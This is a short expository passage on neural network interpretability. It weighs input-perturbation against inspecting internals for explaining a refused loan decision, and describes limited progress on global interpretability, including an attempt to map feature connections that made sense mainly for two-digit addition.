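A refused loan applicant would need an expert to find the cause inside the network and state it in a sentence, and somebody else to check the expert's work. If the bank's network used ten familiar input features, changing them and seeing whether the decision changes would be quicker than looking inside. Looking inside is more useful when the input is a long text, because there are too many possible changes to try and the individual words may not be what matters.

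There has been less progress towards global interpretability. Ameisen and colleagues tried to read the connections between learned features that don't depend on the prompt. Many of the strongest connections linked unrelated features that were never active together, so they had no effect in practice. When they kept only the features that were active on two-digit addition, most of the connections made sense. Nobody has a comparable map of how a large model decides which requests to refuse.
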